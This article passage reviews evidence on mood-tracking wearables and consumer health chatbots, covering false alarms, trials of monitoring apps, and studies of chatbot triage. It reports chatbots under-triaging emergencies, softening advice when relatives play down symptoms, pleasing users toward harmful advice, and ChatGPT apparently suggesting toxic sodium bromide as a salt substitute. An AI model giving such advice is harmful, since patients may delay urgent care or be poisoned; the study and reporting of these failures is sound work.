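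A flawed test can hide the fact that a model works poorly for new people. Suppose that throughout a study Anna is depressed and Ben is well. If the developers train a model on some of each person's days and test it on the rest, the model can learn to recognise Anna's commute and Ben's late nights. It would then classify every test day correctly but be useless for a third person. Testing on people who were not in the training data avoids this problem and matches what happens when somebody downloads the app.

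Models can also fail as people's habits change over the years. BipoSense recruited its patients between November 2014 and June 2016, and the new analysis appeared in June 2026. Many people who sent text messages in 2015 now use messaging apps, so a model that counted texts as social contact could misclassify a sociable person as isolated. A new job or a move to working from home could cause similar errors with movement data.

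Missing data are another problem. Astill Wright and colleagues' review includes a US trial of Livewell, a smartphone programme for bipolar disorder, in which patients completed 78% of daily check-ins in the first week and 47% in week 16. If people are more likely to skip check-ins on their worst days, the app will be missing data from the days when it would be most useful.

### False alarms over a month

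Suppose an app checks for low mood every day, and on any given day it sends a false alarm to 5% of the users who are well. If the days are independent, a well user has a 95% chance of getting through each day without one. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 1 − 0.21 = 0.79

So a healthy person has a 79% chance of a false alarm within a month, and would get about 18 in a year. The company could still truthfully advertise a specificity of 95%, which is the figure for a single day. As with the heart-rhythm alerts, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common depression is among users.

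In practice the days are not independent. As with the hypertension alerts, the same people may get false alarms repeatedly, for example because they work nights. In an extreme case, 10% of users would get a false alarm every other day, or about 15 in the month, and the rest would get none. The average daily rate would still be 5%.

The app could wait for two positive days in a row before sending an alert. If false positives were independent from day to day, this would cut the monthly chance of a false alarm from 79% to about 7%. If the model detects 60% of the days on which a user really is depressed, the app would still have a 98% chance of sending an alert within two weeks, though the average wait would grow from under two days to more than four. For a condition that lasts weeks, the reduction in false alarms seems well worth the delay. But a user in bed with flu for several days could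 easily trigger two false positives in a row, so the real reduction would be smaller.

### Four routes to harm

False alarms matter only if they affect the person who receives them, and a correct score can also cause harm. The evidence for these possible harms varies widely.

| Possible harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score changes how the user feels | A man who woke up refreshed feels tired after seeing a low score | Shown by experiment for short-term feelings; cases of longer trouble |
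| Monitoring feeds rumination | A woman with depression goes over each day's low rating | Supported by cases; trials find no clear harm on average |
| A plausible explanation delays a diagnosis | A user blames late coffee for tiredness caused by sleep apnoea | Plausible only |
| The score prompts a wrong action, or reveals a crisis to nobody who can respond | A "ready" score encourages exercise that makes an illness worse | Plausible only |

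### When the score changes the feeling

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested whether feedback affects the emotions it is supposed to measure. They gave 64 participants feedback from a sensor of electrodermal activity, small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which sweating increases. The signal rises with arousal, which can come from excitement or dread. Each participant received the feedback framed as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of stress, or, in the control version, with no interpretation.

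The framing significantly influenced the emotions participants perceived in themselves. Participants said they had tried to test the system, but they still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged access to their emotions. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected automatic tracking to measure their feelings objectively, which may explain why people would defer to it.

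Sleep feedback has a similar effect. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia* (Gavriloff et al., 2018), people with insomnia wore a motion sensor overnight and then received invented feedback, randomly chosen to be good or bad. Those given bad feedback reported feeling worse during the day than those given good feedback. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a real difference in sleep was the cause.

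Both experiments measured feelings over a short period, and neither shows that a score can bring on a depressive episode. A person who sees a score every morning might learn to ignore it or become more dependent on it. Scores can also make people feel better. Hollis and colleagues suggest that designers could use framing to help people, though an app that gave every user encouraging feedback regardless of the data could falsely reassure someone who needed a doctor.

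These results also complicate validation. If an app displays "stressed" and then asks the user how stressed she feels, her answer will probably shift towards what the app displayed. The developers could then count the agreement as evidence of accuracy, even though the app partly caused it. Asking for the user's rating before displaying the app's avoids this.

The longer-term evidence comes from case reports. Baron and colleagues (2017), in *Orthosomnia: Are Some Patients Taking the Quantified Self Too Far?*, coined "orthosomnia" for a preoccupation with achieving perfect sleep data. They described three patients whose worries about sleep centred on their trackers. Some spent longer in bed to improve their numbers, which can make insomnia worse. Three cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and people may buy sleep trackers because they already sleep badly.

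### Monitoring and rumination

Rumination means going over distressing feelings repeatedly without getting closer to resolving them. An app that asks every evening how bad the day was might leave someone who already ruminates worse off. Most of the trial evidence on this question comes from people with bipolar disorder.

In the first MONARCA trial, 78 patients used either the monitoring app or an ordinary smartphone for six months, according to *Associations between the cortisol awakening response and patient-evaluated stress and mood instability*. The main analyses found no overall effect. Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues (2014) report in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity* that secondary analyses suggested people with the app had more sustained depressive symptoms but fewer manic ones. The team took the possible harm seriously, and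 its plan for later trials called for attention to depressive rumination.

MONARCA II followed 129 patients for nine months. In *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder*, Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues (2019) found that depressive symptoms were 0.61 points higher in the app group (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 2.00), which is compatible with no effect. In sub-analyses, the app group had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones. Patients in the app group also reported a better quality of life and less stress, which suggests that the app did not simply make them feel worse.

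The pattern is a little harder to dismiss because it appeared in two trials, but both came from one research group and tested closely related apps. Researchers who run many sub-analyses will also find some differences by chance. Rumination is only one possible mechanism. Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues note in the 2023 protocol that, across their earlier trials, patients with the app used more lithium, a mood stabiliser. Better treatment of mania could have produced half of the pattern without rumination.

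These trials also provide little evidence about an app that someone uses on their own, because a nurse reviewed the patients' data and contacted them if there were signs of deterioration. The nurse may have prevented some of the harm the app would otherwise have caused, and may also have produced some of the benefit.

Astill Wright and colleagues pooled eight randomised trials of mood monitoring, including the MONARCA trials, with 1,230 participants in total. They express each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores. This lets them combine trials that used different questionnaires. Negative values favour monitoring, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

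| Symptoms | Standardised mean difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Depression in bipolar disorder | −0.08 (−0.31 to 0.15) |
| Mania in bipolar disorder | −0.16 (−0.34 to 0.01) |
| Depression without bipolar disorder, at 6 months | −0.21 (−0.54 to 0.12) |
| Depression without bipolar disorder, at 12 months | −0.25 (−0.49 to 0.00) |

All four estimates lean slightly towards benefit, which is evidence against a large average harm. For depression in bipolar disorder, the interval includes both a small harm and a small benefit. The two estimates for depression without bipolar disorder come from only two trials.

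However, no trial in the review compared monitoring alone with no monitoring. Every programme added something else, such as a nurse, coaching or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. A slight benefit from these additions could have hidden a slight harm from monitoring. Only the MONARCA and Monsenso trials used passive data, so the review has little evidence on apps that infer mood without asking the user.

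Some people could also do badly even if the average effect is near zero. Some people with bipolar disorder report that monitoring worsens their mood by reminding them of their problems, while others say it helps them spot a relapse. Only one trial in the review reported adverse effects. In that Danish trial of Monsenso, three of the 120 participants with depression found the monitoring stressful. The lack of reported adverse effects in the other trials is weak evidence of safety if nobody asked participants about them. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be most harmful for people who cope by suppressing their symptoms, people with paranoia, and people whose partners already use monitoring to control them.

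### A plausible explanation delays a diagnosis

Nautilus' *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* describes a hypothetical person who has been fasting for 18 hours a day, feels tired and is thinking of seeing a doctor. A coaching app finds that the user's stress readings are better after 12-hour fasts and recommends those. The user eats earlier, feels more energetic and decides not to make an appointment. The real cause of the tiredness is an underactive thyroid, which a blood test would have revealed.

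People tend to change their habits when they feel at their worst. Since tiredness varies from week to week, many will feel better soon afterwards whatever they change. This improvement then seems to confirm the app's explanation, even when the explanation is wrong and the advice didn't help.

Other conditions can lead to the same error. In sleep apnoea, breathing repeatedly stops and restarts during the night, so a person may sleep for eight hours and wake up exhausted. An app that records the eight hours could attribute the tiredness to stress or late coffee. An underactive thyroid can slow the pulse, which a readiness score may count as a sign of good recovery. A sleep log does not record heavy periods, so a woman whose periods are making her anaemic could spend months improving her bedtime while the anaemia gets worse. A sleep score can also obscure depression, because poor sleep is one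 of its symptoms and is much easier to accept than the others.

Liu and Liu (2026) warn in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that reassuring answers from consumer health chatbots, some of which now draw on wearable data, may delay a proper evaluation. Neither their argument nor the invented scenario in Nautilus shows how often this happens. The nearest figure is for chatbots. In the King's College London survey, about a fifth of people who had taken a chatbot's health advice had decided against seeking professional advice because of it.

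Trackers could also shorten the wait for a diagnosis. John Jakicic, an exercise physiologist quoted by Nautilus, points out that behaviour often changes before any clinical measure does. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to offer trackers at random to some people with unexplained tiredness and record how long everyone in the study waited for a diagnosis.

### The wrong action, or nobody to act

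In myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), activity beyond a person's limit can make symptoms much worse, often hours or days later. A man with ME/CFS might rest for three days, wake up to a tracker score of 85 and the word "ready", run three miles, and spend the following week in bed. The score reflects his sleep and pulse over the past night and does not estimate how his body will respond to a run. A model trained on healthy athletes would have learned that good numbers mean it is safe to train.

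The app might even fail to detect its mistake. If his readings are still normal on the evening after the run, the software has no data linking the run to a collapse two days later. A pulse alarm on the same watch could help him stay within a limit agreed with a clinician, so the danger lies more in the word "ready" and the advice it implies than in the sensor.

A tracker can also record a crisis without anybody seeing it. A woman with depression might rate her mood at the bottom of the scale for four nights, stop leaving the house and write in the notes field that she can't go on. In the MONARCA trials, a nurse reviewed the data. With a consumer app, her entries may stay unread on her phone or a company's server. If she believes somebody is watching, she may wait for a call instead of ringing a friend or a crisis line, which would leave her worse off than if she had kept a paper diary. Liu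 and Liu raise a similar concern that chatbot users may mistake a warm tone for professional responsibility.

### Evidence of benefit

An app that sent forecasts straight to patients did very well in a recent Korean trial. The Mental Elf's *Can a circadian rhythm app stop depression and bipolar relapse?* describes the trial, in which Yeom and colleagues (2026) enrolled 93 adults with depression or bipolar disorder who had been stable for at least two months. Half used an app that combined Fitbit data with readings from the phone's light sensor. It showed them how regular their body clock was, gave a three-day mood forecast, and recommended when to seek bright light. The other half used an app that looked the same but gave feedback designed to have no effect, including advice to seek light three hours after waking.

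Over the following year, the 38 people with the real app who provided data had 15 recurrences (0.4 per person), and the 42 with the sham app had 53 (1.3 per person). After adjustment, the recurrence rate was 3.39 times as high with the sham app (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 6.17). Psychiatrists assessed the recurrences in person. Neither group had any serious adverse events.

Nine people dropped out of the group with the real app, compared with four in the sham group. The researchers therefore recalculated the result, assuming that the real-app group's dropouts had relapsed as often as people with the sham app and that none of the sham group's dropouts had relapsed. The ratio fell to 1.75 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.88), which still favours the real app.

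This is the best evidence against the view that direct feedback on mood must do harm, but it is one small trial, and the senior author co-founded the company behind the app. Mirim Shin, who wrote the account for The Mental Elf, adds that the sham advice could have disturbed the routine of people who normally got light earlier in the morning. If so, part of the difference would come from harm done by the sham app.

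Unlike an ordinary mood tracker, the app also gave each user something specific and fairly safe to do. The trial can't separate the effect of the forecast from that of the light advice. The participants were seeing psychiatrists, who could have stepped in if a forecast had frightened someone.

Two US trials in the review by Astill Wright and colleagues also found benefits for depression. One tested eCare for Moods, a website with self-monitoring, CBT exercises and messages to a care manager, in 103 people. After two years, its users had fewer depressive symptoms than people with usual care, and for every eight users, one more person remained in recovery than with usual care. The other trial used weekly automated phone calls to ask 204 people about their symptoms. At six months, their scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire had improved by 2.5 points more than the comparison group's.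 Both programmes involved some clinical feedback or guidance, so neither trial is evidence that showing patients a score on a phone without such support would help.

People may value a tracker even if it doesn't improve their symptoms. The Danish trials found better quality of life and less stress, and both patients and clinicians considered the system useful. Hélène Chassay, a graphic designer interviewed by Nautilus, has a history of injuries from overexertion and credits her tracker with showing that hard exercise left her more stressed the next day. She followed its advice on sleep and water and felt more balanced, though she takes it "with a grain of salt". Her account can't establish that the tracker was right, but a product that helps someone stop injuring herself has done some good.

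### The same data with a clinician

The SmartBipolar trial compared monitored patients with and without clinical feedback. Researchers randomly assigned 201 patients in Denmark to one of three groups for six months (Faurholt-Jepsen, Risom and colleagues, *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback*, 2026).

| Group | Daily monitoring | CBT-based content | Clinical feedback |
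|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Mood and other symptoms | Yes | Yes |
| System without feedback | Mood and other symptoms | Yes | No |
| Mood ratings only | Mood | No | No |

The main outcome was mood instability, or how much a patient's mood varied. The estimated difference between the groups was 0 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.16), and they also did not differ in quality of life, stress, or symptoms of depression or mania. The protocol lists Monsenso, the company behind the app, among the researchers' affiliations, so any commercial bias would probably have favoured a positive result.

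In this trial, having a clinician follow the data did not improve how patients felt, which counts against the idea that professional mediation makes a mood tracker work. But every patient was already receiving specialist outpatient treatment for bipolar disorder, and those without feedback could still discuss their mood with a psychiatrist or a nurse. The trial compared more clinical attention with less, so its result may not apply to someone who buys an app because she can't get an appointment.

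The trial also had no group without monitoring, so it can't show whether daily ratings help or harm. With about 67 patients in each group, it could easily have missed a rare event, such as a call from a nurse that prevents a suicide. Patients knew which group they were in, which could have affected how they rated themselves.

The design of SBAA-BD, a German trial, comes closer to isolating the clinician's contribution. According to its protocol, *Effectiveness of smartphone-based ambulatory assessment (SBAA-BD) including a predicting system*, all patients have the same phone monitoring for 18 months, but in the control group the psychiatrist doesn't see the warning signs. The outcomes include the time until a new episode, which matters more to a patient than a small change on a questionnaire.

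A clinician can do things with the data that an app can't, whatever such trials find on average. For *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 developers, many of whom saw clinicians as the people who give an output its meaning. One developer argued that any data shown to a patient should make the next step clear and shouldn't "send them down a rabbit hole of Googling".

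A chart showing three months of shorter sleep, less movement and a rising pulse would give the tired woman's GP a reason to ask what else had changed in that time. If the woman says she feels cheerful but the chart suggests otherwise, the GP has to work out whether she is hiding something or the model is wrong.

Kostick-Quenet and colleagues propose that the clinician and patient agree in advance on what the system monitors, when the patient sees the results, what reading leads to action, and what happens when the data contradict the patient's own account. Such a plan could spare a patient who ruminates from seeing a daily score. It is still a proposal based on interviews, and it wouldn't remove a worry that Kostick-Quenet and colleagues found among clinicians in the earlier literature, that discussing charts in appointments will leave less time for what the patient has to say.

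False alarms also take up much of the time spent on review. If a clinic follows 200 patients with the app from the earlier example, and nearly all of them are well, it will get about ten false alarms a day. At five minutes each, these take 50 minutes, on top of the time needed for correct alerts. A nurse could review weekly summaries instead, which would save most of that time, but a patient who reached a crisis just after one review might wait almost a week for the next.

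## Patients who ask a chatbot for a diagnosis

A chatbot has only what the patient types, so the patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, often without knowing which ones matter. OpenAI says over 200 million people a week consult ChatGPT about their health (The Spokesman-Review, *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*).

### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people work out what is wrong with them and where to get help. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel. Participants read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had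 considered.

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of them. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

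| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | Odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) | No significant difference |

Fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users named a possible cause. The odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher in the control group, which means that at most about 48% of that group succeeded. Using a chatbot made people worse at naming a possible cause than using their usual sources, but no better or worse at deciding where to go for care. That decision probably matters more, because someone who goes to the emergency department with the wrong illness in mind will still see a doctor. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

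On their own, the models identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, so many participants would have taken the wrong one even if they had all described the case perfectly and followed the advice.

### Where the information was lost

During the conversations, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5%. About 26 correct suggestions per 100 cases were therefore lost before the model replied, and at least 34 more between the model's reply and the participant's answer.

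Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant gave only part of the necessary information in the first message, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Others asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation.

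Two participants given the same scenario, a headache caused by bleeding around the brain, described their symptoms to GPT-4o. Both mentioned terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. A doctor would have asked the first participant how quickly the headache started, so the model was partly responsible for the missing information.

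The larger drop in accuracy came after the model had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have trusted the model because it sounded confident or human. The models also made mistakes, and one recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in a single conversation. Some participants handled such errors well, including one with the kidney-stone scenario who noticed that the model had misinterpreted the symptoms and guided it back to the right answer.

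The participants were not in pain or frightened, and they had a written description of their symptoms. Real patients have to notice their symptoms before they can report them, but they also know their own bodies and have more reason to read carefully. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people can often find with a search engine. Bean and colleagues note that the results might differ for rare conditions.

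The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time the study appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues call the results a lower bound and say it is unclear whether newer models' higher test scores would help real users. A newer model might reduce the first loss by asking better questions. It could reduce the second by giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, but a wrong recommendation would then do more harm.

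None of the newer studies described below repeats the experiment with human participants and a control group, so they can't show how far the gap has narrowed. Researchers often use a second language model to play the patient, which is cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. Their scores were also unrelated to how difficult real people found each scenario.

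### From a first message to a medical question

Suppose a tired 41-year-old woman types "always exhausted, probably stress?" into a chatbot. Her message contains one symptom and a guess at its cause. To make it usable, someone has to ask how long she has been tired, how she sleeps, whether she still enjoys things and whether her periods have changed. She may not mention her periods unprompted, because she has no reason to connect them with tiredness.

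Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, call the gap between a patient's message and a usable medical question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 outpatients that they cite, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. Most tests of medical chatbots skip history-taking because they use written cases that already contain the relevant facts.

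Duke University School of Medicine reports that the questions real patients ask may assume a wrong diagnosis or the wrong drug, and that chatbots' tendency to please people makes harmful advice more likely.

On 28 July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases, each of which began with a vague, harmless-sounding message and became more worrying as the patient revealed more. One case began "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". Over the next three messages, the patient mentioned having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection, breathing strangely and planning to go to sleep. These are warning signs of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

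Each model handled each case twice, once with no special instructions and once with instructions to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care, and write a summary for a clinician.

| What the model did | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
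| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary that the patient could read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Giving advice first isn't always dangerous, since small sips of water won't hurt someone with food poisoning. But a patient who reads three paragraphs about fluids and toast may close the app before reaching the questions at the end. In another case, a woman on hormonal contraception had a sore, swollen calf after a long journey, and these can be signs of a blood clot. Without the instruction, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a clot. They did better when the first message was "chest hurt", which already sounded alarming.

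The instruction didn't help the models ask for the right facts. In a further test, a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about. The diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once the patient mentioned skipping insulin, every model identified the danger.

This demonstration used four cases. It did not compare the models with nurses or doctors, who also fail to ask some questions, and it included no harmless cases to show whether the instruction makes a chatbot tiresome or alarmist. The models' final advice was usually cautious. However, the results show a weakness that a test of medical knowledge can't detect, because a model that can explain what skipped insulin means may still not ask a patient about it.

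### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of the tool, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. They wrote 60 vignettes covering 21 medical specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. They then collected 960 responses by running each vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

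ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes. In one asthma case, it advised the patient to wait even though its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure. When family or friends played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

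Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the tool's suicide alert, which gives the number of a US crisis line, appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they intended to harm themselves.

ChatGPT Health's 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from only four vignettes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the released data and found that only these four, two describing asthma and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), had the emergency department as their sole correct answer. Each was tested under 16 conditions, giving 64 responses, of which 33 were not urgent enough. These were 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) and five of the 32 DKA responses (16%), so a test with a different mix of emergencies could have produced a very different rate.

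Fraile Navarro and colleagues also objected to the format of the original prompt, which made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in four formats. Two of the six models also converted the free-text answers into letters.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable urgency, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
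|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the measured rate of missed emergencies. Typical free-text advice for a case of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) without test results was to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring models were instructed to ignore conditional advice like this, so they often recorded the answer as "within 24 to 48 hours".

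The effect did not always go in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department for an asthma patient in four of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in free text. In the first version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded from such results that natural conversation corrects the models' triage errors. They have withdrawn that claim because free text did slightly worse in their larger test.

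Their reply shows that 52% is not a usable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. The team couldn't test the product, which was unavailable in their region. In the original data, ChatGPT Health gave the less urgent answer in 15 of 16 responses to the asthma case without test results, and the six other models also under-triaged that case most of the time in every format. A physician who checked some of the answers doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible choice in that case, but this is one physician's opinion against those of three others.

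The finding about friends and family is harder to attribute to format, because the format was the same whether or not somebody played down the symptoms. The reply also does not address the finding about crisis alerts.

Neither team let the patient send a second message. In the replication, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on something the patient had to check or watch for. This can be good advice if the patient owns a glucose meter, reads the whole answer and acts on the result. But the Oxford participants often failed to pass on even one correct suggestion, so a vomiting patient may well fail to carry out a plan with three conditions.

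### Psychiatric emergencies

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots can recognise a psychiatric emergency from a written message. They used 112 vignettes, a quarter of which described patients who needed immediate assessment. The other patients could wait 24 to 48 hours, a week or until a routine appointment. A language model turned each vignette into a message from the patient or someone close to them, and the chatbot assigned it to one of these four levels of urgency.

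The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Many of these responses noted that the person was getting much worse but recommended care within 24 to 48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of these cases, and in 95.6% of cases overall, so a rule that referred only low-confidence cases to a clinician would have missed every one of these errors.

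Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the four levels. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. This is the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, and it suggests that the chatbots differ mainly in how readily they classify a case as urgent. A person who spends a night in an emergency department with a problem that could have waited may ignore the next warning.

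Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. When two clinicians rated the same vignette, they chose the same level only 63% of the time, and they agreed less on the two middle levels than on the extremes.

The 5.5% is far lower than ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, but the cases and the systems were different. Weilnhammer and colleagues also made the task easier by including all the facts needed to judge the urgency in every message. The median message was 564 words long, whereas someone in a crisis is more likely to write one line, and someone with paranoia may ask for help with a neighbour's spying and never mention their health. Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a consumer health chatbot, and Microsoft paid for the clinicians' ratings.

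### Judging more than urgency

A chatbot could correctly judge how urgently a patient needs care and still fail a patient who doesn't understand the advice. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test, SAFE-Triage, for tools that patients use before they reach an emergency department. It covers clinical performance, communication with the patient and the summary passed to clinicians. Evaluators combine human ratings, automated measures, ratings by a language model and simulated cases of dangerous or rare diseases.

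A study tested two triage tools on 10,030 cases from hospital records. One was a language model with written instructions. The other asked mostly fixed yes-or-no questions and used a statistical model to estimate urgency. The language model under-triaged 13.1% of cases, meaning it rated them less urgent than they were, and the fixed-question tool under-triaged 29.8%.

Clinicians preferred the language model to the fixed-question tool on all 13 of their criteria. They gave both tools some of their lowest scores for asking enough questions, the same weakness that Hua and colleagues found. An evaluator who looked only at the text might have chosen the worse tool, because the fixed-question tool's answers were shorter and easier to read by a standard formula. That tool also gave the same urgency level every time the researchers repeated a case, but this consistency is no advantage when the level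 is wrong.

The comparison is shaky, partly because the clinicians knew which tool they were rating. The fixed-question tool received a "no" for any symptom missing from the records, whereas the language model's simulated patient could answer "unknown". The two tools also ran partly on different versions of GPT. All 10,030 patients ended up in hospital, so the study can't show whether either tool would correctly tell a healthy person to stay at home.

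The framework's list of criteria is more useful than its verdict on these two tools. However, the criteria don't cover what the Oxford study measured, which is what a member of the public decides to do after using the tool. Two graduate students represented the public in the framework's evaluation, and their ratings of communication hardly correlated with the clinicians' ratings.

### Why harm is hard to count

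A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, and for three months he ate sodium bromide instead of table salt (sodium chloride). He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre; the upper limit of normal is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital.

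Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told the man. He couldn't recover the conversation, according to 24 Chasa's *Учени сигнализират*, a Bulgarian newspaper report. Digital Trends states that ChatGPT told him to swap table salt for sodium bromide, while Illingworth writes only that he read there that bromide could replace chloride. The difference matters because bromide can replace chloride in some uses unrelated to food. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian or therapist* (2025) reports that when his doctors put the question to ChatGPT themselves, it again suggested bromide and didn't warn that it was toxic. This makes his account plausible but doesn't establish what he asked or read.

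*Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the preprint of a paper in *Nature Health*, uses the case to explain why such harm is hard to detect. The doctors learned only after days of treatment that the man had consulted ChatGPT. If a doctor had given him the same advice, it would probably be in his medical record, and if a medicine had poisoned him, his doctors could have reported it to a drug regulator. A chatbot conversation may be available only to the user and the company that runs the chatbot.

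A case of harm is counted only if the patient sees a clinician, mentions the chatbot and remembers or shows what it said, and the clinician then reports the case. If, to use invented figures, half of harmed patients saw a clinician, a fifth of those mentioned the chatbot, and clinicians reported a tenth of the cases they heard about, one case in 100 would be counted (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). The step where patients mention the chatbot is clearly weak, since many physicians in the American Medical Association's survey had never heard a patient mention AI.

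Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, mentions two databases that accept reports of chatbot incidents, but no government requires anyone to use them and most people have never heard of them. The reports can show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. Clinical trials could measure the rate, but most of the trials of chatbot harm that Reiter has seen used people pretending to be patients. The AMIE study in Boston used real patients, but physicians supervised it to prevent harm.

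Delayed care caused by a chatbot's advice is even harder to detect than poisoning. A blood test can show bromide, but a man who stays at home with chest pain because a chatbot attributed it to indigestion may look like any other patient who sought care too late. If he dies at home, people may not think to check his phone for the conversation.

In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, about half of the answers from five chatbots were problematic, and 19.6% were highly problematic. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, chatbots often said these were unproven but suggested some anyway, according to HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026). The researchers chose topics prone to misinformation, so the rate may not hold for health questions in general, and many people who read a bad answer won't act on it. A cancer doctor quoted by HealthDay has seen more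 direct harm in patients who arrive crying because a chatbot told them they had six to 12 months to live.

Specific errors can also disappear before anyone has measured them. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question, and none repeated the bromide suggestion. The test was informal, and nobody can repeat the man's exact wording, but the result is still a reason not to treat the case as typical of current models.

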